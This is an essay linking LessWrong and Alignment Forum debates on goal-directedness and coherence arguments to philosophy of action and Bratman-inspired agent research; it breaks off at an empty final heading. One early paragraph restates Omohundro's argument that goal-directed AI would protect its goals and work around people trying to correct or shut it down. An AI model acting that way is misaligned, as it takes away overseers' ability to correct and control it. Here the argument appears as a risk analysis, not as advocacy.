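# Goal-directedness in alignment-forum debates and in the philosophy of action

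## The question and the terms it uses

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances. For example, a driver who finds the usual road closed takes another one to work, whereas a stone rolling downhill stops at the first wall. Since 2018, writers on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, have argued about what it takes to have a goal and whether an artificial intelligence with consistent preferences must have one. Academic philosophers had already been publishing on both questions for decades. Would reading them have saved the forum writers time, or made their arguments better?

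LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started it in 2009. The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 for more technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers of both sites vote and comment, sometimes for years after a post appears, but neither site has academic peer review.

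The forum has never agreed on a definition of goal-directedness. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, a wiki page that collects about 80 posts, describes it as the property of a system "aiming at some goal", and the December 2024 version still notes that the idea needs formalization. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes it as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Neither phrase specifies how varied the circumstances in which the system pursues an outcome must be, or whether the system has to represent that outcome internally.

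Goal-directedness matters because well-known arguments for catastrophic risk from AI rely on it. A capable enough system that steers towards an outcome will look for ways round whatever blocks that outcome, which may include people who want to correct the system or switch it off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with goals would turn those goals into utility functions and protect them from modification. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so even a slightly wrong goal could set a powerful system against the people around it. Engineers may be able to reduce this danger by building capable AI without goals, unless every sufficiently capable AI has them, in which case safety depends on getting the goals right.

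A common argument that highly capable systems will have goals was based on consistency. An agent whose choices break certain rules loses something it could have had without giving up anything else. A system far more intelligent than people would not leave such losses for people to notice, so it would look to them like an expected utility maximiser. This is an agent whose choices can be described as always picking the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, and many people think such agents are dangerous. Shah (2018) set out this reasoning in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* and denied that it shows the system has goals. New posts were still linking to his in May 2026.

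### Utility and the four axioms

These rules come from academic decision theory, so the forum writers knew some of the academic work from the start. Yudkowsky (2017) begins *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by granting that expected utility appears in all the textbooks, and asks why an AI should care.

Decision theorists start from preferences between options. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as preferable as A. A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so their averages are meaningless. If one pair of prospects has utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 would keep the same order but raise the second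 pair's average to 5, making it the higher one.

To measure how much an agent prefers one thing to another, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, brought in lotteries. Suppose you like Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam as places for a holiday. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. The sum behind this, 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1, is the lottery's expected utility. In general, for a lottery L with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, which have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

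EU(L) = p₁ · u(O₁) + p₂ · u(O₂) + …

This assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found four conditions that determine which preferences fit this assumption.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then mixing each of them with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order as it was. A lottery with probability p of A and otherwise C is no better than one with probability p of B and otherwise C.
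- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

All four have critics. Continuity implies that some gamble between losing your life and winning $10 is worth taking. People take such a gamble when they cross a busy street to pick up a $10 bill, though the implication can sound absurd. Independence is harder to reconcile with ordinary judgement. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If both options stop paying $2,400 on the same 66 tickets, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many people prefer the chance at $2,500. The economist Maurice Allais published this pattern in 1953. It violates Independence, because the shared 66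 tickets should make no difference, and no utility function over the prizes can reproduce it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. This is the standard example of a representation theorem, a proof that a utility function can describe any preferences that satisfy given axioms. Leonard Savage later proved a stronger one, in which the agent's preferences determine her probabilities as well as her utilities. The theorems don't imply that the agent calculates anything, and they don't restrict what she values. The function may assign high utility to human welfare or to paperclips.

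### A money pump

The usual argument that preferences should satisfy the transitivity axiom is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, in each case strongly enough to pay one cent to swap for the drink it prefers. It starts with a cup of tea and 100 cents.

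| Swap | Reason for accepting | Cents left |
|---|---|---|
| tea for cocoa | prefers cocoa to tea | 99 |
| cocoa for coffee | prefers coffee to cocoa | 98 |
| coffee for tea | prefers tea to coffee | 97 |

The agent is back where it began but three cents poorer, and after 33 rounds it has one cent left. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(cocoa) > u(tea). *Coherence theorems*, on the explanatory website Arbital, which has close ties to LessWrong, gives the same example with pizza slices. It also includes Omohundro's version, in which a person with circular preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland wastes her money on taxis.

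Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the pump, as it stands, works only on an agent that does not look ahead. Suppose the agent knows that exactly three offers are coming. At the third it would swap coffee for tea, so taking the second offer means ending up with tea. It prefers cocoa to tea, so it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and avoids exploitation, ending with cocoa and 99 cents.

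Gustafsson repairs the argument by rearranging the offers. The agent again holds tea. The dealer first offers to let it keep the tea and end the dealing for one cent. If it refuses, it may swap its tea for coffee for free, and if it refuses that too, it may swap its tea for cocoa. If the agent reached the last offer, it would take the cocoa. Foreseeing this, it would take the coffee one step earlier, since it prefers coffee to cocoa. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means ending up with coffee, and the agent prefers tea minus one cent to coffee. So its foresight leads it to pay, although three refusals would have left it with both the tea and the cent.

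The repaired pump still has disputable premises. For instance, Gustafsson assumes that what is rational at each step depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, which rules out sticking to an earlier plan of refusing everything. He defends this assumption at length. He offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he claims only something that is almost a money pump.

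This kind of reasoning, which argues for the axioms from losses by the agent's own lights, is called a coherence argument. Philosophers normally use it to conclude that a rational agent *should* satisfy an axiom. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that people in AI safety use it to conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy the axiom. Establishing that prediction requires more than a norm of rationality. It also requires an explanation of why building or training such agents would bring them into line with the norm. Thornley also insists that the conclusion of a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because the argument, unlike a representation theorem, depends on substantive assumptions that may be false.

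### Three academic literatures

Philosophers of action ask what makes an event an action. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's classic version of the question, he asks what more there is to my raising my arm than my arm going up. If a sleeper's arm rises because someone tickles him, nobody has raised an arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the most widely accepted answer is the causal theory, on which an event counts as an intentional action because of its causal connection to certain mental states. Donald Davidson, who gave the theory its modern form, started from how we explain actions. Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, but that is not why he went. On Davidson's account, the difference is that only the first desire and belief caused the trip. Later writers,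 especially Michael Bratman, gave intentions a role that desires cannot fill. Most of this work concerns human beings acting for reasons, but a forum writer who wants to know whether a machine has goals cannot assume at the outset that it has beliefs and desires that could cause its behavior.

Philosophers of decision theory ask what the preference axioms mean and what they require of anyone. Dreier (1996) remarks in *Rational preference* that the mathematics is in good order but "utility" and "preference" have no single clear meaning. Many economists treat preferences as just choices or dispositions to choose. Completeness then holds automatically, because an agent who faces two options must end up doing something. Most philosophers treat preferences as judgements that explain choices. On that view, an agent may have no judgement about whether two more literate people would be better than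 two more people living to sixty, and many deny that rationality obliges her to form one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another puzzle, close to the forum's own. The representation theorems seem to show that having consistent preferences is the same as preferring the means to your ends, yet there are many ways to be consistent, and surely not all of them serve the ends a person really has.

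Philosophers of mind and of biology ask when it is legitimate to attribute goals to a system. Their cases include thermostats, plants and insects as well as people. One influential proposal is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly observes that ants building a nest, or a cat stalking a bird, act in a sense that a fire burning a log does not. This literature's question is the closest of the three to the forum's, because it does not assume that the agent is human or that it deliberates.

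### Shortening a dispute and sharpening it

Earlier academic work would have *shortened* a forum dispute if it already contained the point that settled the dispute. It would have *sharpened* the dispute if it contained a distinction that changes a claim made there. An older idea does not meet either definition merely by resembling a newer one.

The claim that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences is an example of one that can be sharpened. If preferences are dispositions to choose, the claim is true of anything that chooses, and nothing about danger follows from it. If they are judgements of what is better, the claim is stronger and may well be false. A writer who knows the difference has to pick one of these claims and defend it. Shortening is a stricter standard, because it depends on what had been published at the time. Gustafsson's 2022 book could not have ended an argument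 in 2018, but forum writers could have read the revisions of the money pump he published in 2010 and 2013.

Nobody can know how the forum's debates would have gone if its writers had read different work, so any verdict of this kind is partly a guess. A published argument helps only those who find it, and the two groups used different words. Someone searching for work on goal-directed AI had little reason to open an article on practical rationality in the journal *Theory and Decision*. Grace warned at the start of her 2021 post that she had not read everything on the topic even on LessWrong, "let alone more broadly". A reader who does find the right article must also see that it is relevant to machines, although its author had people in mind, and must then accept its argument. That is a lot to expect where philosophers disagree among themselves, as they do about completeness and about the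 causal theory of action. Rediscovery can also be quick. A forum writer who could work out a point in an afternoon, but would have needed a month to find it in the journals, lost little by not having read them.

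## Action and intention in philosophy, 1957 to 1987

Philosophers of action in this period argued mostly about intention, which people ascribe in three ways. A woman may intend to review a book next week, open the book with the intention of reviewing it, or turn its pages intentionally rather than by brushing them with her sleeve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task is to find what unites the three.

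Four accounts from the period still shape the subject. Elizabeth Anscombe started from intentional action, Donald Davidson from the intention with which someone acts, and Michael Bratman from plans for the future. Harry Frankfurt started from a more basic distinction between movements a creature makes and movements that merely happen to it.

### Anscombe and the question "Why?"

Anscombe, a British philosopher who had studied under Wittgenstein, proposed in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason, such as what she hopes to achieve. The question does not apply if she can truthfully answer that she did not know she was doing it, so a guest who hums without noticing is not humming intentionally. The question still applies if she answers "no particular reason", because she is only saying that she has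 no further purpose. People often doodle intentionally in this way.

Anscombe's main example is a man moving his arms up and down. When repeatedly asked why, he answers that he is operating a pump, that he is pumping water into a house, that he is poisoning the people who live there with the water, and that he thinks their deaths will bring world peace. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answers also show the means and ends in the man's own reasoning. His pumping may also frighten a squirrel, but he does not do this intentionally, because it is not part of that series of answers. An observer could list every effect of his arm movements and still not know what he was trying to achieve.

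She also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. You have to look at the board to find out what a teacher is writing, but the teacher does not. Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list doesn't match the basket, the man has bought the wrong things, whereas if the detective's notes don't match it, the notes are wrong. Anscombe called knowledge of one's own intentional action practical knowledge, and it resembles the shopping list because it sets the standard the action has to meet.

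Davidson objected with the case of a man who presses hard on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, but doubts that he is succeeding. If all ten copies come out, he has made them intentionally, although he did not know or believe that he was making them.

Anscombe's defenders reply that the verdict depends on whether the man can try again. If he can check the copies and make more, he knows that he is making ten, just as a woman can know that she is crossing the street although a car may stop her halfway. If he has only one attempt, making ten copies would be too accidental to count as intentional. But this reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose a man is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some of them are broken, but not which. His happens to be sound, and he fills it by ordinary pumping, so his success is no accident. Yet he can say only that he thinks he is filling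 it. Davidson proposed a weaker condition, that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description that makes the action intentional. The man at the cistern meets this condition because he knows that he is pumping. Davidson's condition fits both cases, but it gives up part of what made Anscombe's claim striking, that people can know events in the outside world as directly as they know their own minds.

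### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied that a reason could cause an action. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. A. I. Melden, whom Davidson opposed, had argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. A driver's desire to signal is not logically independent of his signalling, since nothing he did would count as signalling intentionally without that desire. But this connection holds only between descriptions of the desire and the action. Similarly, a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun's action and the burn are separate things.

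Davidson made his own argument in a 1963 article, the earliest of those collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). He wrote that anyone who acts for a reason has a favorable attitude toward actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this attitude and belief together the primary reason. The attitude may be a moral principle or a passing urge, and the agent need not think the action worth doing. For example, a man may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing it worth doing.

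Larry had two such pairs, one about a haircut and one about a cream soda, but only the first was his primary reason for going to the barber. Davidson raised the same difficulty for Melden's example of a driver who lifts his arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that lifting his arm is the way to do it, so he had a reason to lift his arm, but he may have lifted it to wave to a friend. We can't determine why he lifted it by adding more facts about driving and its conventions. On Davidson's view, the driver was signalling if his reason for signalling caused his arm to go up.

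Philosophers who reject causes here need another way to tell which reason an agent acted on, and some appeal to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which she finds delicious and considers healthy. If she would have eaten it without the taste but not without the health benefit, she ate it for her health. Defenders of this view hold that such facts describe her purpose and do not rest on causes. A causal theorist can reply that something must make these facts true, and that Mary's mental states are the obvious candidate. Both sides can still accept the test, which would also work for goal-directed behavior.

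### Causation in the right way

Davidson himself found the most serious difficulty for the causal theory. In a 1973 article, he described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally.

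Philosophers call this route from thought to movement a deviant causal chain. It is a problem for any definition of action as movement caused by mental states of a specified kind, because those states might cause the movement by making the agent nervous. Davidson concluded that the states must cause the movement "in the right way", but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

Causal chains can also go wrong outside the agent. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. One can reply that a killing is intentional only if it happens roughly as the killer planned, and this one did not. David Armstrong suggested a condition of this sort. It is harder to apply to the climber, because the odd step in his case occurs between his attitudes and the movement of his hands,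 before anything outside him could depart from a plan.

Later philosophers have tried several repairs. Alfred Mele required that the agent's intention be the immediate cause of the movement. But nerve signals come between an intention and any ordinary movement, so this condition needs a way to separate acceptable intermediate steps from unacceptable ones. Others require that the movement respond to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose, unlike one whose hands were merely shaking, would have worked his fingers differently if the rope had been sticky, and would have changed his behavior on discovering that a latch fastened the rope to his hips. This gives a reason to treat the two climbers differently, but defenders of the idea still have to specify which circumstances matter and how finely the movement must respond to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no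 agreed solution, and some philosophers think the problem has no solution.

Davidson kept his theory despite this. If a reason explains an action only by causing it, causation is necessary for acting on a reason, even if nobody can state sufficient conditions. He also denied that the right beliefs and desires guarantee an action. Someone may want a result, believe that a certain step is the best way to get it and be able to take that step, yet not take it because they never connect the desire with the belief. He compared this to failing to draw a conclusion that one's beliefs entail.

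### Frankfurt on guidance

Frankfurt, an American philosopher, argued in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that causal theorists were wrong to distinguish actions from mere movements by what came before them instead of by what happens while they occur. In his own example of a deviant chain, a man at a party intends to spill his drink as a signal for a robbery to begin, but the plan makes him so anxious that his hand trembles and the drink spills. Frankfurt expected every list of prior causes to face a counterexample like this one. He also objected that if actions and mere movements differed only in their histories, a person halfway through an action could know that it was one only by knowing how it had started, which he thought was false.

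Frankfurt distinguished actions from movements that merely happen by looking at what goes on during the movement. He called a movement purposive if some mechanism is ready to correct its course when something interferes. Your pupils widen purposively when the light fades, but you do not widen them. For Frankfurt, an action is a purposive movement that the agent guides. A spider walking across the ground guides the movement of its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the same movements merely happen to the spider.

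Guidance does not require constant intervention. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he never brakes or turns the wheel. He still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene if necessary. A video of the descent might therefore look the same if he had fainted.

On Frankfurt's account, an agent can act without a primary reason or a plan, and a spider can act without any idea of what it is doing. The nervous climber did not act, because he was not guiding his hands when they opened. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action classed the spider's walking as "purposeful or goal directed activity", above involuntary behavior and below intentional action. Frankfurt called any movement an agent guides "intentional", but he distinguished this from intentional action in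 the ordinary sense, which involves some deliberateness or self-awareness.

Frankfurt did not explain what makes guidance the agent's own. Widening pupils and a walking spider both depend on mechanisms that correct their course. He held that in action the working of the mechanism is the agent's guidance of her behavior, whereas the pupils depend on a mechanism with which the person cannot be identified. This restates the distinction without giving a test for it. A homing missile also corrects its course, and Frankfurt's account leaves open whether the missile guides itself or only contains a part that does the guiding. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, tries to fill this gap by using psychological research to explain what it is for an individual, rather than a part of it, to guide a process.

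Causal theorists have answered Frankfurt mainly by adopting his idea. Kieran Setiya, for example, holds that in simple cases of intentional action a desire causes the behavior and then continues to guide it towards the desire's object. Because the cause is still at work during the movement, this answers Frankfurt's complaint about histories. Someone who holds this view can accept guidance and still require a mental state, and so disagrees with Frankfurt about the spider only if spiders lack such states. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of teaching notes, presents the spider as an objection to Davidson, followed by the question of whether we are sure that spiders don't have intentions.

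### Bratman's planning theory

Davidson's article "Intending", also from 1978, revised his account. In 1963 he had held that intentions were not states of any kind. On that view, to say that James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother is only to redescribe his going in terms of his reason for it. This account needs an action to redescribe, but a person may intend to build a squirrel house and never take a step towards building it. Davidson now accepted that she is in a state of intending. Having accepted that this state can exist before an action, he saw no reason to deny that it is also present during the action. He later wrote that he had been wrong to expect intending to be easy to explain, and that it had come to seem the basic notion.

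Davidson identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman, an American philosopher later known for his work on plans, objected that people often have to choose between equally good options. Suppose you find Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally attractive for your one vacation this year. If intending to go to Daytona Beach means judging it better, you can't intend to go there unless you stop finding the two equally attractive. If it means only judging Daytona Beach to be no worse, you judge the same of Poughkeepsie, so you already intend to go to both, although you know you can't.

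Bratman thought that Davidson had overlooked what intentions are for. He set out his alternative in "Two Faces of Intention" (1984) and *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Intentions help with both. Deciding on Daytona Beach in January ends the deliberation and lets you book a hotel, and your friends can plan around your absence. The plan is partial at first, and you fill in the flights and the packing later.

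A desire does not settle what you will do, even when combined with a suitable belief. You may want clean teeth and believe that you need a dentist to clean them, yet do nothing about it for months. Wanting to go to the dentist only counts in favor of going, whereas intending to go settles the matter unless you reopen it. This is why Bratman held that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Some philosophers, such as Neil Sinhababu, still defend the reduction.

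Intentions also have norms of their own:

- Consistency: an agent's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true.
- Means-end coherence: if she intends an end and believes that she has to intend a certain means in order to achieve it, she should intend that means.
- Stability: she should not reconsider an intention without good cause.

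Because an agent's intentions should be consistent, the ones she already has filter her later options. Once you intend to be at Daytona Beach in the second week of March, you rule out a concert in Chicago that week unless it is attractive enough to make you reconsider the trip. Means-end coherence requires you to work out how to carry out your intention, including how to get to Daytona Beach. You then use your beliefs and desires to choose among the options that pass the filter. An agent who compared all available options by expected utility every time she acted would have no such filter, though she might often make the same choices. The theory's attention to limited time also appealed to computer scientists, who began to build models of it in 1988.

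Bratman denied that intentions work by adding reasons, because people could then justify almost anything by deciding to do it. If you irrationally decided on a trip that you had no good reason to take, the decision itself could make the trip reasonable. In 1987 he defended the norms as useful habits that help people get what they rationally want in the long run. But following a generally useful habit can still lead you to do something foolish today. He later adopted John Broome's suggestion that means-end coherence forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that intending some means is necessary, and failing to intend the means. You can therefore comply by giving up the trip. Critics including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that there are any such norms beyond the reasons for and against the actions themselves.

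### Aims, intentions and side effects

Bratman used the norm of consistency to argue that people can aim at something without intending it. His example is an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile toward a target in each. He gets a reward for hitting either target. The machines are linked so that hitting one target ends both games, and if he is about to hit both at the same moment, both machines shut down. The man knows this but plays both games anyway, because he judges that the better chance of hitting one target outweighs the risk of a shutdown. If he hits the first target in just the way he was trying to, he has hit it intentionally.

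The natural explanation is that the man intended to hit the first target. This follows from what Bratman called the Simple View, that doing something intentionally always involves intending to do it. But he treated the two targets alike, so if he intended to hit the first, he also intended to hit the second. Since he knew that he could not hit both, his intentions would be inconsistent with his beliefs, and he would be irrational. Yet he was not playing irrationally. Bratman concluded that he did not intend to hit either target. He intended to try to hit each of them, and a "guiding desire" to hit each one directed the corresponding hand.

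Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that are very like intentions. We would naturally say that the man plays each game with the intention of hitting its target, but Bratman has to treat that phrase as ambiguous. One could instead keep the Simple View and treat consistency as a norm that good reasons can outweigh, as they do here. Other philosophers suggest that the man partly intends to hit each target, just as one can partly believe something. Philosophers who reply in these ways reject different parts of the argument, but every account has to allow for an agent who rationally steers towards two outcomes that he knows to be incompatible. An observer who inferred goals from his hand movements would find two, but would be wrong to infer that he expects or plans to achieve both.

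The book's best-known example distinguishes an effect that an agent intends from one that the agent merely expects. Two bombers want to help defeat the same enemy in a war. The terror bomber plans to terrorize the population by bombing a school and killing the children inside. The strategic bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the bombs will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He regrets this but decides that the attack is worth it. Both men expect to kill the same children, but only the terror bomber seems to intend to.

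Bratman tested this by looking at how an intention affects later reasoning and action. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they will be at school, while the strategic bomber has no such problem to solve. Suppose each man then considers moving some troops and realizes that this would alarm the enemy into evacuating the school. The terror bomber's intention rules out the troop movement because it is inconsistent with his plan, whereas the strategic bomber's plan gives him no reason to reject it. If the children moved to another building, the terror bomber would change his target to follow them, but the strategic bomber would still bomb the factory.

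Bratman argued that the strategic bomber need not intend the children's deaths, even though he considered the whole outcome and chose it. A clear-headed agent has to take expected side effects into account when she chooses, but need not make them part of her plan. Nobody could coordinate her activities if her plan had to include every effect she foresaw. The strategic bomber is still responsible for the deaths, and may have killed the children intentionally in an everyday sense. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who takes a job pumping water to a household and keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned. It counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, although he does not intend to.

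### What a system needs in order to act

The four accounts set different requirements, and each has a characteristic case that fails them.

| Philosopher | Requirement | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | The agent represents what she is doing, and knows it without observation | Someone humming without noticing |
| Davidson | A belief and a desire cause the movement in the right way | The climber whose nerves loosen his grip |
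| Frankfurt | The agent guides the movement while it happens | The spider whose legs a boy moves with strings |
| Bratman | The agent has a commitment that shapes her later reasoning | Someone who wants clean teeth but has not settled on going to the dentist |

Anscombe and Davidson state requirements for intentional action, Frankfurt for action of any kind, and Bratman for intending. Bratman allows that people do some things intentionally but spontaneously, without a plan, so his requirement applies only to agents that plan. A walking spider meets Frankfurt's requirement and probably none of the others. The strategic bomber meets all four requirements in bombing the factory, but he is not committed to killing the children in the way Bratman requires.

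Philosophers had not agreed on a definition of action or intention by 1987, and they still have not. In his master's thesis, *Towards a convincing account of intention*, Conradie (2014) assessed Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman against five requirements, including that an account explain the three uses of "intention" and how intention relates to knowledge. He concluded that none met all five and proposed his own theory. The literature contained several definitions of an agent, and there were good objections to each.

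Philosophers disagreed most widely over whether anything can act without intentions. Davidson held that acting for a reason requires beliefs, and that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs. He assumed that animals lack this concept, so in his view they cannot act intentionally. He also held that every action is intentional under some description, which seems to commit him to saying that a cat stalking a bird does not act at all. Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions, although they cannot express them.

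In a 2009 article, the British philosopher Helen Steward rejected Davidson's starting point. She cited psychological research suggesting that children recognize agents before they ascribe beliefs to anyone. Their concept of an agent at that age is less demanding than Davidson's. It involves a subject with attitudes towards objects around it and some control over its own movements, and many animals fit it. Others add that it is hard to see how human agency could have developed unless infants and animals have some simpler kind.

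Tyler Burge, an American philosopher of mind, went further in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms", also from 2009. He argued that agency came before perception and other kinds of representation. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating the hairs on its surface. Burge counted this as primitive agency because the whole organism behaves in a coordinated way that serves its functions, whereas digestion takes place only in a part of it. A paramecium could meet this condition and still fail Steward's, since she requires some form of subjectivity and there is little evidence that a single cell has any. Burge's appeal to the whole organism is also an answer to the question Frankfurt left open of what makes guidance the agent's own, though it is unclear how to apply it to something that is not an organism.

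## The use of Bratman's theory in AI research, 1988 to 1995

A year after Bratman published his book on plans, he and two AI researchers used its theory to design a machine. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that any real agent, human or robot, takes time to think, and that the world may change meanwhile. AI planning programs of the time searched for a series of actions that would achieve a given goal, usually assuming that nothing would change before they acted. Decision theorists took the options as given and asked which had the highest expected utility. An agent with unlimited computing power could recalculate this at every moment, but a real agent that tried might lose its best option while still calculating.

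### A filter on options

The 1988 design, known as IRMA, builds Bratman's filter on options into a machine. The agent stores beliefs, desires and intentions, and its intentions make up its plans. It also has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about what actions achieve what. A recipe becomes a plan only when the agent adopts it. The agent then reasons in five steps:

1. A means-end reasoner takes a plan that still has gaps and proposes ways to fill them. If the agent plans to read a certain book today, it may propose the library and the bookstore.
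2. An opportunity analyzer proposes further options when the agent notices a change around it, whether or not they serve an existing plan.
3. A compatibility filter blocks any option that the agent could not carry out together with its plans. For instance, a plan to spend all its cash at lunch rules out buying the book with cash, but not with a credit card.
4. A filter override, which runs alongside the filter, contains a list of conditions under which the agent considers a blocked option anyway.
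5. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options against one another and adds the result to the agent's plans.

The filter saves time only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggested that it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. They accepted that a filter this simple would sometimes let through an incompatible option or block a compatible one.

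The override is harder to design. If every surprise triggers it, the agent's plans save no deliberation, and if too few do, the agent carries on with plans that no longer make sense. The paper calls an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of a blocked option, and bold when it does not. Its example is an imaginary robot, Rosie, which sets out to repair a computer display by replacing the picture tube and brings a new one.

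| What Rosie finds | Reconsiders? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Yes | Turns it up, which is far cheaper, so caution pays |
| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better | Yes | Repairs it, but loses more time deliberating than it gains |
| The old tube can be repaired but will soon fail again | Yes | Replaces it as planned, so the deliberation was wasted |
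| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Boldness doesn't pay |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | No | Boldness pays |

In the last case, Rosie knowingly passes up a spare tube that it would have preferred if it had compared the two. Bratman and colleagues did not count this against the robot, because comparing the tubes would have taken more effort than the better one justified. The money pumps described earlier leave out this effort. An observer who also left it out would think Rosie was doing badly by its own standards, and might wrongly expect a smarter robot to behave differently.

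No designer can build an agent that reconsiders exactly when doing so is worthwhile. The override would need the outcome of the deliberation beforehand, and the agent could then switch to the new option without deliberating. The designer has to settle for a policy that works well on balance, such as always reconsidering when an expensive part is at stake. Philosophers are still looking for a general rule. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a more recent philosophy paper, objects that the detailed proposals so far either suit only one kind of task or need too much computation. It proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible prospect has enough value in a respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. For Rosie, that respect might be the price of a part.

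### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

The 1988 paper contained no experiments. Martha Pollack, who co-wrote it, and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld to test such ideas. Tileworld is a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare cautious agents, which reconsidered their plans at every opportunity, with bold agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering. They concluded that commitment to plans was a useful way to control reasoning.

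Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated earlier experiments in a richer Tileworld. In the original Tileworld, the agent's only goal was to fill holes, so it had little to deliberate about. The new version gave the agent several kinds of goal, required it to manage its fuel, and awarded more points for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of environmental change. The least committed agent interrupted its work to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan. Each of the 154 combinations ran 51 times for 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square.

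More committed agents tended to score higher, although beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. On average, the most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was not large, but it was statistically significant from level 3 (p < 0.0025) to level 50 (p < 0.02), and clearest at level 20. It was not significant at level 1, the slowest rate, where an agent could sometimes complete every task and scores varied widely, or at level 60, the fastest, where both agents failed at almost everything.

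The advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank as Tileworld changed faster. Pollack explained this by two problems that both get worse with faster change. An agent that deliberates too much has less time to act, which favors commitment. But an agent that ignores new options misses opportunities, and each missed opportunity matters more when the agent can complete only a few tasks. Tileworld is deliberately artificial, and Pollack was testing an idea she had helped to develop. Still, the experiments turned Bratman's claim about the use of intentions into a measurable prediction, which held in this setting.

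### Intention as choice with commitment

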